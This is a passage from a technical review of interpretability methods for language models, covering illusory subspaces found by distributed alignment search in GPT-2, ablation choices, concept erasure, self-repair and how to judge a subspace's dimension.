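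The whole-layer result could also occur if the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the position signal but push the answer in opposite directions. Their effects would cancel when the whole layer is swapped, but not when only one subspace is. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they think it unlikely that strong contributions would cancel so exactly, or that this would happen in every MLP layer along the route. Their best evidence is that when they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. Since such a direction can be found in a layer with random weights, finding one in the trained layer is little evidence of what that layer learned.

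### What the reply disputes

Wu and colleagues object to treating a null-space component as a sign of a problem. The inputs determine how a layer's activations vary, and nothing in training requires that variation to avoid the null space of the next matrix. If the null space covers three quarters of the dimensions, a direction that correctly represents a variable will usually lie partly in it. They say they would regard a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

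They also show that a direction everyone accepts can fail the row-space test. In the three-unit network, the row space of the output weights is the line along (0, 2, 1). The intended direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the same inputs as before, patching along the row-space part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

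Their calculation is correct, but it doesn't cover the other direction, whose result depends on whether the row-space part is rescaled to length 1 before patching. The table compares the two directions. Neither paper reports the 40% figure or the rescaled results, which can be calculated from the network's weights.

| Direction | Output after full swap | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
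|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 (20% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |
| "Illusory": (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 5 | 2.6 (40% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |

Without rescaling, the illusory direction does better on the test than the intended one. With rescaling, both row-space parts become the same vector, (0, 0.89, 0.45), so the test cannot distinguish the two directions. Rescaling matters because a patch uses the vector once to measure the difference and again to write it back, so halving the vector's length quarters the effect. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales, and say this makes the intended direction look even more illusory. The arithmetic shows the opposite, because rescaling lengthens the row-space part and restores its full effect.

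The small network also differs from the GPT-2 MLP in ways that matter for the test. Its row space is a single line, so any direction that affects the output leaves the same remainder. That remainder is not dormant, because (0, 2, 1) overlaps with the third unit, which carries the signal. The MLP's row space has 768 dimensions, so the remainder depends on the starting direction, and even after rescaling it kept only 13.5 of the original 46.7 percentage points. Swapping the small network's whole hidden layer also gives the full effect, whereas swapping the whole MLP gives none. The counterexample therefore shows that the row-space test isn't reliable by itself, but it doesn't support the MLP direction, which also fails the whole-layer comparison.

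### Whether 4.2% is a finding

Wu and colleagues also question whether anyone would have been misled. GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and swapping along the MLP direction changes the answer as predicted only 4.2% of the time. They read the low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure, and by the usual standard of IIA they are right. They add that a percentage fall in the logit gap can make a trivial change look large. For example, if the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap would halve but the answer would stay the same.

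The gap in these sentences is not trivial, however. A fall of 46.7% would leave odds of between 6 and 7 to 1 in favour of the correct name, down from about 35 to 1. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one may shift the odds substantially without changing the answer. Three components with this effect would together be enough to change it. Their point seems fair for single components, so a low IIA cannot show that a component is irrelevant.

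When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they obtained an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's hidden activations, close to the original figures. They obtained 0% in the MLP's output. We would expect this if the 4% relied on the null space of the output matrix, because the matrix maps that part of the activation to zero, but a drop from 4% to 0% is weak evidence. Both groups conclude that the position signal is in the stream and not in this MLP. They disagree about whether a small but real effect along the MLP direction should be called an "illusion".

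The effect is stronger in factual recall. Makelov and colleagues searched the MLP layers of the larger GPT-2 XL for directions that replace one fact with another, so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Many of these swaps changed the answer outright, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the null-space part or swapped the whole layer. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts, and that the hypothesis behind it was only "return the source's answer", which many directions could satisfy. Both objections are sound, so the experiment is a poor example of how careful researchers use DAS.

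The result is still informative about model editing. ROME changes a stored fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the output weights of one MLP layer. Earlier work found that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening along one direction of the hidden layer. When they removed the intervention's null-space part, it barely changed the probability of the new answer. An edit can therefore succeed by using a pathway that is normally dormant, so its success is not evidence that the layer stored the fact.

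### Why the residual stream is safer, and harder to test

On ordinary sentences, the S-inhibition heads' signal bypasses the layer-8 MLP through the residual stream, and a patch inside the MLP can add a second signal alongside it. After layer 8, the stream at the last position contains everything earlier components have written there, so none of them can send a signal around a patch at that point to later layers at the same position. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for subspaces at bottlenecks like this one.

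The row-space test is harder to apply in the residual stream. Together, the later heads read every direction there, so a test against everything downstream could not reject any direction. Makelov and colleagues therefore used what was already known about the circuit to narrow the test to the three name-mover heads. They stacked these heads' query matrices, each with 64 rows, and used the 192-dimensional row space of the result.

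The learned stream direction has 91% of its length in that 192-dimensional row space, where a random direction would have about 50%. Removing its null-space part reduced the fall in the gap only from 140.7% to 127.5%. But the null-space part still produced a fall of 13.9%, whereas the null-space part of the MLP direction produced none. The name movers do not respond to this part, so other components must, and the circuit contains backup heads that do similar work. The row space is therefore a useful approximation to what matters for the task, but some of what matters lies outside it.

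Other evidence supports the stream direction without relying on the row-space test. The direction has a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of the name movers' attention. This similarity is informative because DAS used the model's final answers, while the gradient used only the attention scores of three heads. Patching along the gradient direction reduces the gap by 111.5%, and patching along only its row-space part, which has 98% of its length, reduces the gap by 106.5%. Both directions separate the two kinds of sentence clearly, and the S-inhibition heads write along the learned one. Together these results connect ordinary inputs, the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. A successful swap cannot establish that connection by itself. However, much of this evidence depends on the kind of circuit analysis that exists for very few tasks.

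The bottleneck argument rules out a route that begins earlier at the same position and goes around the patch. But the swap could still work through a later component that ordinary inputs never activate, or by changing how much other positions attend to the patched one.

### Experiments with known hidden pathways

Researchers usually cannot tell which successful swaps rely on an unused pathway, because they do not know the trained model's mechanism. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes harmless from pernicious changes that push an activation away from its natural values. A change is harmless if the model's behaviour does not depend on it, and pernicious if it recruits a hidden pathway or triggers dormant behaviour.

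To make the distinction testable, Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small and three larger models of up to about 7 billion parameters. They added units that read a later MLP layer's input, and set each unit's threshold just above the highest value it reached on any test prompt. The pathways therefore do nothing until an intervention pushes a unit past its threshold. Switching them off after a successful swap shows whether the swap depended on them. In some versions, the pathway's output went through existing neurons instead of new ones.

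One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". When Liu and Chen ran DAS on this task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, more than half of the effect came from those pathways in 81–100% of successful swaps. For subject–verb agreement, the share was much lower in GPT-2 small (0.2–7%), where the natural signal is strong, but it reached 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. All of these interventions were in the residual stream, so patching at a bottleneck did not prevent DAS from finding a shortcut later in the model.

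Comparing the patched activation with natural ones did not identify the false successes. On the pronoun task, swaps that worked through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine swaps did. Liu and Chen did better by checking later layers. They limited each later MLP neuron to the range it takes on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of its preference for that answer the model lost. In GPT-2 small, penalising unusual activity in later layers during the search cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

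These experiments show that DAS will use a shortcut if there is one, but not how often trained models contain one. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps by standard methods relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The one exception came when the researchers excluded the main directions of variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found from the search. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successful swaps for subject–verb agreement then relied heavily on such neurons (49 of 154 when they excluded one main direction).

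The 0.8% figure is evidence only about pathways that this method can detect. The method caught 80–94% of false successes when planted pathways drove neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. It also examines only MLP neurons at the last position, so it misses pathways that run through attention.

### Comparing a direction with the whole state

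Attention turns out to matter in a broader comparison. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare each learned direction with a swap of the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training and copies everything the model computed there. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and g the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation. When the changes are small enough for a linear approximation, swapping everything changes the score by gᵀΔ, and swapping along a unit direction v changes it by (gᵀv)(vᵀΔ). The largest possible effect of one direction is

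½(gᵀΔ + ‖g‖‖Δ‖),

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between g and Δ.

If g and Δ are perpendicular, as in the disconnected and dormant pair, swapping the whole activation has no effect, but swapping along this halfway direction does. When g and Δ are neither perpendicular nor parallel, the same formula shows that swapping along a single direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation. In the three-unit network, where Δ is a multiple of (1, 0, 1) and g is (0, 2, 1), the maximum effect is 2.08 times the correct change. A search for the largest effect would find roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), which is neither the intended direction nor the illusory one. Swapping along it moves the output from 1 to 9.3 when the source value is 5.

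Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in the residual streams of six models with up to about a billion parameters. At 16,489 of them, swapping a DAS direction trained with the usual cross-entropy loss had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation. At 4,300, the DAS swap changed the score even though swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other region in the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

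Some effects were larger, including one at the last word of a sentence. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping along one direction at the end of "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very" produced 49% of the full effect at layer 12, while swapping the whole activation there produced at most 4.2%. A swap at the last position of the residual stream can therefore also work through a pathway the model does not use.

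Holding attention patterns at their original values removed 75% of the summed effect at the 4,300 sites. A learned direction can increase attention to a position that would otherwise have received little. This helps explain why the result differs from the 0.8% that Liu and Chen report, since their method does not cover attention and they counted only swaps that changed the answer.

The excess came mainly from the training objective. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation at each site, instead of pushing towards the source's answer, the learned directions had nearly the same effect as the whole activation. The position direction in GPT-2 small fits this pattern. Makelov and colleagues trained it to change the logit gap as much as possible, and it gave 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. The excess was much larger in the MLP, where the direction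 gave 46.7% and the whole layer −8%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz do not claim to settle whether such effects are illusions or latent structure. Their comparison measures how much of an effect the model itself produces at a site, not whether the model uses a particular direction. It would not detect the illusion in the three-unit network, because the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole hidden layer. So for the position signal in GPT-2 small, the size of the effect is weaker evidence than the fact that the S-inhibition heads write along the direction and the name movers read it.

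## Necessity tested by removing a subspace

A subspace is causally necessary for a behaviour if the model fails to produce the behaviour once the residual stream's component in that subspace carries no information about the input. Researchers test this by ablation, which replaces the component, so the result depends on the replacement they choose and on what they count as a failure.

In GPT-2 small, for example, if we set the position signal to a neutral value of 0, the fit by Wang and colleagues predicts a logit gap of 0.99, all of it from the name signal. The model would still favour "Mary", but at odds of about 2.7 to 1 instead of 35 to 1. Resample ablation would leave the position signal intact in about half the sentences and invert it in the rest. The average gap would again be 0.99, but the model would prefer "John" in about half of them. These are predictions from the fit, not measurements.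 If they hold, the position signal is necessary for the full gap, but whether it is necessary for the right answer depends on the ablation.

### What each ablation leaves in place

Zero, mean and resample ablation all keep the part of the activation outside the subspace and let later components recompute their outputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that resample ablation, like mean ablation, deletes only what varies across the reference inputs. If every reference sentence describes someone giving something away, both methods preserve that information, while zero ablation deletes it.

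| Replacement | What it keeps inside the subspace | When it produces an unusual activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | When the component is normally far from zero |
| Mean | Whatever is constant across the reference inputs | When the values form clusters and the mean falls between them |
| Resample | Whatever is constant, plus a value from a real input | When that value conflicts with the rest of the activation |

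Some researchers prefer resample ablation because they think zero and mean values both take the model too far from activations it could produce, an argument cited in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). But zero is not always worse than the mean, since *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero in image networks did much less damage than setting them to their means.

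An ablation can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information, which can mislead later components. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant a* that keeps the model's output as close as possible to the original:

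a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the model's normal output, M(X; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than a*. Since a* carries no information about the input either, any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing.

On indirect object identification, ablating the median attention head or MLP layer with this method did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Most of the importance these components appeared to have under those usual methods therefore came from the replacement value. The experiment ablated whole components, but the definition also applies to a direction.

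Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three methods on one scale. They take a pair of inputs that differ in the variable under study. If m is the midpoint of the component's two values and Δ is the partner's value minus the input's own, then replacing the component with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The dose multiplies the signal, which is a component's difference from its average over the two paired inputs. If the component is 8 on one input and 2 on its partner, the average is 5 and the signal on the first input is 3. A dose of 1 leaves the component at 8, a dose of 0 removes the signal and sets the component to 5, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, the partner's value.

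| Replacement | Dose when the original value is 8 | Dose when the original value is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.67 | 1.67 |
| Mean (5) | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, drawing 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Resample, drawing 8 | 1 | −1 |

In this example, zero ablation overshoots a full swap on one input and strengthens the original signal on the other, so it does not remove the signal. Mean ablation is neutral here because the two values average 5. In real data, the midpoint varies from pair to pair, so mean ablation can shift a pair with a small Δ by an amount that is large relative to Δ.

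### Two copies of one feature

When an activation holds the same feature twice, each copy can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose the activation is (y, y), where y is 0 or 1. An OR reader outputs 1 if either copy is 1, and an AND reader outputs 1 only if both are. The copies always agree on ordinary inputs, so the two readers behave identically unless an intervention makes the copies differ.

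*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses such gates to explain why the direction of a patch matters. Restoring a value in a run where the behaviour is absent tests whether the value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it in a normal run tests whether it is necessary. The table shows the results of both tests for one copy and for the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), which covers both copies.

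| Intervention | Resulting activation | OR reader | AND reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent, first copy switched on | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Feature present, first copy removed | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Feature absent, diagonal switched on | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Feature present, diagonal removed | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

One copy is sufficient but not necessary for the output 1 under the OR reader, and necessary but not sufficient under the AND reader. A swap test run in both directions would not reveal this difference, because patching one copy when the base and source differ gives the predicted output half the time with either reader.

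The diagonal passes both tests with both readers. It contains everything that varies, so it can fairly be said to carry y. But its success does not show whether both copies are necessary or one would be enough. Testing that requires changing one copy without the other, which creates activations that no ordinary input produces.

### Whether deleting a direction deletes the information

Researchers often fit a probe, delete the direction it uses, and treat the drop in task accuracy as a measure of how much the model needs the probed information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe on the edited activations to test whether the deletion had removed that information.

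Jiang used five kinds of small four-layer network: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). Jiang trained each kind four times on each of three tasks, which gave 60 networks. In Parity, the network tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd. In S₃, it tracks the result of a series of permutations of three objects. In Dyck-2, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. In 58 of the 60 networks, deleting one direction changed the accuracy of a newly trained probe by no more than 0.02.

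Jiang explains this with the two-copy activation (y, y). If the probe uses only the first copy, deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a fresh probe can read y from the second. If the copies are exact, a probe that weights them equally would find the diagonal direction (1, 1), and deleting it would leave nothing. But noise often tilts a probe away from the direction in which the feature is written. Suppose the activation is (y + n, n), where the noise n is 0.1 or −0.1. A probe can cancel the noise by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Deleting that direction still leaves the sum of the coordinates, y + 2n, which is at most 0.2 when y is 0 and at least 0.8 when y is 1, so a fresh probe can again read y without error.

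On Dyck-2, deleting one direction reduced the networks' task accuracy by nearly a third, while deleting random directions with similar variance had almost no effect. This is evidence that the networks depend on that direction, but not that they need the information about nesting depth, because a newly trained probe could still read the depth after the deletion. A small drop in accuracy is evidence against the direction being necessary, but the network may still need the same information in another form. A small drop is even weaker evidence if the activations barely vary along the direction. For a pretrained Mamba model on Parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and deleting it reduced accuracy by 0.02%.

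To remove the information itself, Jiang used iterative null-space projection:

1. Train a linear probe and project its direction out of the activations.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and project out its direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance, or until a limit is reached (100 of the 128 dimensions in the small networks).
4. Delete all the collected directions while the network runs, and measure its task accuracy.
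5. Do the same with a random subspace of equal dimension.

The last step matters because deleting many arbitrary directions can itself harm the network. (LEACE, a method that computes an erasure directly, may need far fewer directions.) The table gives averages over four runs for some of the combinations. "Drop" is the share of its above-chance accuracy that the network lost.

| Task and model | Directions deleted | Fresh probe's accuracy (chance) | Drop | Drop with random subspace |
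|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 46% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 97% | 0% |
| S₃, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 (0.17) | 98% | 2% |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 93% | 59% |

Jiang reports that on Parity and S₃, deleting a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%, while deleting the larger subspace reduced it by 78–98% in nine of the ten combinations. An appendix, however, lists single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two Parity models, so the difference may be smaller in some cases. Jiang concludes that the networks rely on representations that had looked inert.

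The random control supports this for Parity and S₃, although it matches the number of directions but not their variance. On Dyck-2, deleting any 100 of the 128 dimensions is destructive. Deleting 32 gives a more informative comparison, since the transformer lost 83% with the probe directions deleted and 4% with random ones deleted.

But the erasure was often incomplete. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some runs reached the limit before the probe fell to chance. The LSTM on Parity lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy, yet a fresh probe still recovered the answer 86% of the time. By Jiang's argument, that drop shows that the network depended on the deleted directions, not that it needed the information. The best evidence that a network needed the information comes from the two Mamba-2 rows, where the probe fell almost to chance and the network failed.

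One Mamba network gave the opposite result on Parity. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a fresh probe scored 0.514, close to chance, but the network's accuracy did not fall. The network could have used a non-linear encoding that the probes could not detect. This is puzzling, though, because Jiang made the deletion after the last of the four layers, where only a normalisation and the output head remain. If the head is linear, it is almost a linear probe, so its success suggests that a fresh probe should succeed too. The normalisation might supply the missing non-linearity, or the fitted probe might have missed a readable signal, but one such network is not enough to tell which.

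Complete erasure was harder in pretrained models. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on Parity and Dyck-2 and allowed the removal of up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. Erasure reached chance in only 4 of the 16 runs. Performance on Parity still dropped by 71% for Pythia and 89% for Mamba, compared with less than 3% for random subspaces. On Dyck-2, Pythia's performance dropped by 92%, but removing a random subspace also caused a 42% drop. A feature in a wide model can therefore remain readable after a third of the stream is removed, and removing that much makes it hard to tell what caused the damage.

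### When later components compensate

Removing a subspace can also look harmless because later components make up for the loss. Wang and colleagues saw this in the indirect object identification circuit, where backup heads took over when the name movers were ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They resample-ablated one attention layer at a time. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer and late MLP layers suppressed it less. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70% of the lost effect.

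Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds straight to the logit of the correct next token. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalisation. Ablating a head tends to shorten the residual stream's vector, and the normalisation then scales up the rest. With zero ablation, this effect sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been increasing it.

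Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues propose one: the apparent repair comes from components that already oppose the signal in the normal run. They model a later component's contribution as

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the dose given to the earlier component. If γ is negative, the later component is a counterweight. Suppose an earlier component adds 3 logits and a counterweight subtracts 1. Removing the earlier component's signal also removes the opposition, so the total falls by 2, and it looks as if the model has repaired a third of the damage.

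Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that some backup behaviour needs no special response to damage, but it doesn't show that all of it works this way, because they chose the 81 directions for their links to words about truth and falsity, and the linear pattern broke down beyond a full swap.

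On either account, a small drop may understate what the subspace contributes. To check, we can repeat the ablation with the suspected backup components frozen at their original outputs. If the drop grows, those components were compensating. Freezing the name movers as well would hide the effect we want to measure, because the position signal affects the answer through their attention.

### Damage to other tasks

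A large drop can mislead too, because removing something the model needs for every task will also hurt performance on the task under study. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for this problem in circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, across five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit's attention heads and MLP layers did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition, so these circuits were necessary by the usual standard.

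The circuits were not specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or by 5.4 points more with a different method of finding circuits. The circuits shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLP layers. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

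A random control cannot detect a shared hub, because a hub matters more than a random component for almost any task. The same could be true of a subspace, though Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to directions than to whole components. A website on standards for interpretability claims, in *Criterion I3 — Specificity*, recommends two further tests:

- Patch the same subspace to see whether it also changes an unrelated variable, such as the number of the object (singular or plural) when the claim concerns the number of the subject. It should not.
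- Ablate the subspace with the same strength on an unrelated task. The damage should be much smaller there.

A useful control for the position signal would keep two names in the sentence but ask for something that does not depend on which one is repeated. Researchers should also report the model's loss on ordinary text before and after the ablation, since a few control tasks cannot cover everything a model does. A rise in that loss would suggest general damage, but an unchanged loss is weaker evidence that the ablation was specific, because damage to a few rare tasks would barely affect the average.

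### Whether necessity needs stronger evidence than intervention

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that patching evidence does not establish necessity. They distinguish three levels of causal question: whether two things are associated, what happens on average when we intervene, and what would have happened in one particular case. Patching, they say, answers the second kind of question by showing that an intervention on a set of components S changes the model's average output. Necessity belongs to the third kind. For a particular input x₀, it requires that

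y(x₀ with S set to 0) ≠ y(x₀).

They say that this needs a model of the causal structure that specifies what stays fixed, and that evidence from interventions is not enough.

Joshi and colleagues' argument is right about patches that produce a behaviour. With the OR reader, one copy can switch the output on, but the output survives when we remove that copy. The argument applies less well to patches that corrupt a normal run, which Heimersheim and Nanda treat as tests of necessity. Joshi and colleagues recommend running both kinds of patch in practice.

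The claim that interventions cannot establish necessity is harder to accept for a transformer than in medicine, where we cannot give a patient a drug and also observe how the same patient would have fared without it. McGrath and colleagues describe the network as a deterministic causal model, in which the input fixes every activation. We can therefore run x₀ normally, run it again with S set to 0, and compare the outputs. This is the comparison in the formula, and an ablation experiment makes it for every input it tests.

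Joshi and colleagues' point about holding things fixed still matters, because setting S to 0 is only one way of removing it, and the result can change if we use the mean instead or freeze the backup heads. The formula also concerns the component, not the information in it. Ablating a direction in GPT-2 small can show whether the model still answers "Mary" without that direction's usual value, but it can show what the model would have answered without any information about position only if the ablation has removed that information everywhere the model could use it.

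## The smallest dimension that works

If we patch the whole residual stream at every position after one layer, the later layers receive exactly what they received on the source input, so the model gives the source's answer. When the base and source differ only in the variable under study, this counts as a perfect swap. The swap would succeed in any model, so it shows nothing about how the model stores the variable. A successful swap is informative only if the subspace is small enough that the swap could easily have failed.

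A small dimension also gives a search less freedom. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional stream means setting k(d − k) free parameters. In GPT-2 small, that is 767 parameters for a single direction and 131,072 for a 256-dimensional subspace. But a small dimension doesn't guarantee that a subspace is a real part of the mechanism. The misleading subspace that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP layer was one-dimensional.

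### Four meanings of dimension

Researchers use "dimension" for at least four different quantities, which can differ widely for the same activation. For example, an activation with five coordinates might encode the day of the week. Each day has an angle θ, with Monday at 0° and each later day 51.4° after the one before. The first two coordinates are (cos θ, sin θ) and the next two are (cos 2θ, sin 2θ). The fifth is unrelated to the day and has a standard deviation of 10. Later components compute the day from the angle of the first two coordinates and don't use the other three.

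| Smallest subspace that... | Dimension | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| steers the model to one chosen day | 1 | Adding a large multiple of Sunday's direction turns any day into Sunday |
| transmits every day in a swap | 2 | The later components need both coordinates of the first circle |
| must go before linear probes fail | 4 | A probe can read the day from either circle |
| holds most of the variance | 1 | The fifth coordinate has 98% of the variance |

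When the days of the week lie on a circle, patching a single direction cannot transfer every day. Suppose the base is Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), and we patch only the first coordinate. Thursday and Friday both have −0.90 there, so either source produces (−0.90, 0.78). The nearest day to that point is Thursday, so the swap from Friday fails. A tilted direction would separate Thursday from Friday, but patching it would leave the perpendicular part of the base unchanged, so some days would still be unreachable. This limit applies to real models, because Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle in language models. Other variables with many values may also need several dimensions. For example, Merullo and colleagues report three for an item's position in a list.

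Variance is a poor guide to any of the other quantities. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that in six models with residual streams of around 5,000 dimensions, 30 principal components hold 40–90% of the variability. Those components may not be the ones that matter for a given task. Wang used the weights of six models to find a two-dimensional subspace that differs from the one given by principal components. Deleting it destroyed 82–96% of the models' ability to copy a repeated sequence.

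### How few dimensions erase a concept

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves an exact result for erasure. If a concept has k classes, removing at most k − 1 dimensions is enough to make it linearly unreadable, meaning that no linear probe achieves a lower loss than a constant guess, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss.

The proof uses each class's mean activation. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score on the class's mean activation, and for a convex loss, the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average score. If all classes have the same mean, the probe therefore does no better than a constant guess. Removing the directions along which the class means differ from the overall mean is thus enough to erase the concept. The k classes give k such differences, but these sum to zero when weighted by class size, so they span at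 most k − 1 dimensions.

Iterative erasure removes more because it deletes the directions that probes use, which aren't always the directions along which the class means differ. In the earlier activation (y + n, n), where y is 0 or 1 and n is noise, the class means are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so deleting the first coordinate erases y completely. Iterative erasure instead deletes the probe's noise-cancelling direction first. Because y is still readable afterwards, the method has to delete the remaining dimension too, which leaves nothing of the activation.

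LEACE measures the concept along the probe's direction but subtracts it along the difference in means. If the two values of y are equally common, it turns (y + n, n) into (n + ½, n), which removes y and keeps the noise. LEACE changes the activations less on average than any other linear edit that erases the concept. Parity has two classes, so by this theorem one dimension would have been enough at the layer where Jiang's iterative method deleted dozens.

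The guarantee covers only linear probes, at one place in the model, on the data used to compute the means. A later MLP layer might recover the concept from a non-linear trace and write it back in a form that linear probes can read.

### How Boundless DAS learns a dimension

Ordinary DAS needs k in advance, so finding the smallest k that works means repeating the search for many values. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this with Boundless DAS, which learns the dimension along with the rotation. It gives each variable a start b₁ and an end b₂ among the rotated coordinates, and gives coordinate i the weight

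mᵢ = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) · sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β).

The weight is near 1 between the boundaries and near 0 outside them. The patched activation mixes the base x and the source a in these proportions:

Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ Rx + m ∘ Ra],

where ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The temperature β controls how sharp the boundaries are. If b₂ is 100 and β is 50, the second factor is 0.51 for coordinate 98 and 0.49 for coordinate 102, so gradient descent can move the boundary smoothly. At a β of 0.1, the same factors are almost exactly 1 and 0. Training lowers β from 50 to 0.1, and the final test rounds every weight to 0 or 1.

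The experiment used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, which had to say "yes" only if a price fell between two limits. The hypothesised algorithm has two true-or-false variables, one for each limit. Its best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.86, about equal to the model's task accuracy of 0.85. In successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400.

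That is a lot for a variable with two values, and there is no reason to think it is the minimum. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in ordinary DAS, with no penalty for width, so training shrinks the boundaries only while the extra coordinates raise the loss, for example by copying the other variable from the source. Coordinates that don't affect the loss can remain. The learned width is better read as an upper bound, and running ordinary DAS with k fixed at 1, 2, 4 and so on would show how much of it the variable needs.

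### Reading a curve of dimension against effect

Such a series of runs gives a curve of effect against dimension. The curve needs a baseline because even random subspaces have larger effects as their dimension grows. The projector VVᵀ averages (k/d)I over random k-dimensional subspaces, so to a linear approximation, swapping a random subspace produces on average k/d of the effect of swapping the whole activation. The curve supports a small dimension if it rises far above this baseline at small k and then levels off near the effect of the whole swap. A curve that rises above the effect of the whole swap needs an explanation, since Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that a trained direction can have a larger effect than everything the model computed at that site.

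Wu and colleagues made the comparison at only one width. At layer 10 of Alpaca, replacing the learned rotation with a random one while keeping the learned width reduced the IIA from 0.83 to 0.53, close to the chance level of 0.50. This shows that the choice of subspace matters, but not whether a tenth of the learned dimensions would work as well.

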